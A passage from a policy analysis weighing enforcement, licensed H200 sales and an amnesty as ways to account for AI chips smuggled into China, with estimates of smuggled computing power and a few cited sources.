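| Licensed sales replace all smuggled H100s and H200s from 2027 | 1.8 million | High |
| Amnesty at signing registers half | 1.05 million | Depends on whether smugglers expect it |
| Enforcement, then amnesty | 800,000 | As above |

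Tighter enforcement supports the aims of the controls, and each new case adds to the evidence on smuggling. But it does nothing about the 1.1 million H100e that would already be in China by the end of 2026. It may also make the remaining trade harder to trace, since the smugglers who avoid getting caught will be the careful ones. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. If smugglers respond by moving to countries with weaker records, inspectors could have fewer missing chips to trace but less evidence of where they went.

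Chatham House argues that controls work only with shared institutions, and that Washington's policy changes have made planning difficult for its partners. This also affects the count, because inspectors would need records from the countries the chips passed through. A government that has just lost its supply of servers may be reluctant to share its records.

Licensed sales would produce excellent records, but only for chips up to roughly the level of the H200, and smugglers are already moving to faster ones. On Epoch AI's assumptions, the slower half of the chips smuggled in 2025 came to about 130,000 H100e and the Blackwells to about 350,000. Even if lawful H200s replaced all the slower chips, they would remove only about a quarter of the smuggled computing power. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, since Beijing kept most licensed H200s out in 2026.

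In return, China would get about 880,000 H100e of computing power from the 880,000 chips that Washington approved, while licences could displace at most 260,000 H100e of smuggling in two years. IFP lists approved sales first among four reasons why America's lead of 50 to 100 times in chip production has become a lead of only about ten times in the computing power each side can use. It adds that, while supply is short, every chip sold to China is one fewer for American organisations. Congress seems to share the concern. A House committee voted 42 to 2 in January for a bill that would ban exports above a certain level of performance and let Congress block individual licences, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). People who favour licensed sales for commercial reasons can fairly cite better records as a further benefit, but the records alone would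 not justify the sales.

An amnesty is the only one of the three that reaches chips already in China. A surprise amnesty would do little to weaken the controls, because by then the halt itself would be holding back frontier training. But a surprise is unlikely, because the idea already appears in a widely read scenario and negotiations between the two governments would leak. Smugglers who expected a pardon would have less to fear in the final year, and buyers would pay more for chips they could soon register openly.

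Stricter enforcement beforehand would limit this and give holders a reason to take the offer, as the UBS list seems to have done for Americans with secret accounts. Governments could also restrict the amnesty to chips that manufacturers sold before a cutoff date earlier than the announcement. Nvidia and the server makers know when they sold each machine. In the known cases, the false entries concern the buyer and the destination, and the smugglers had no reason to falsify the date.
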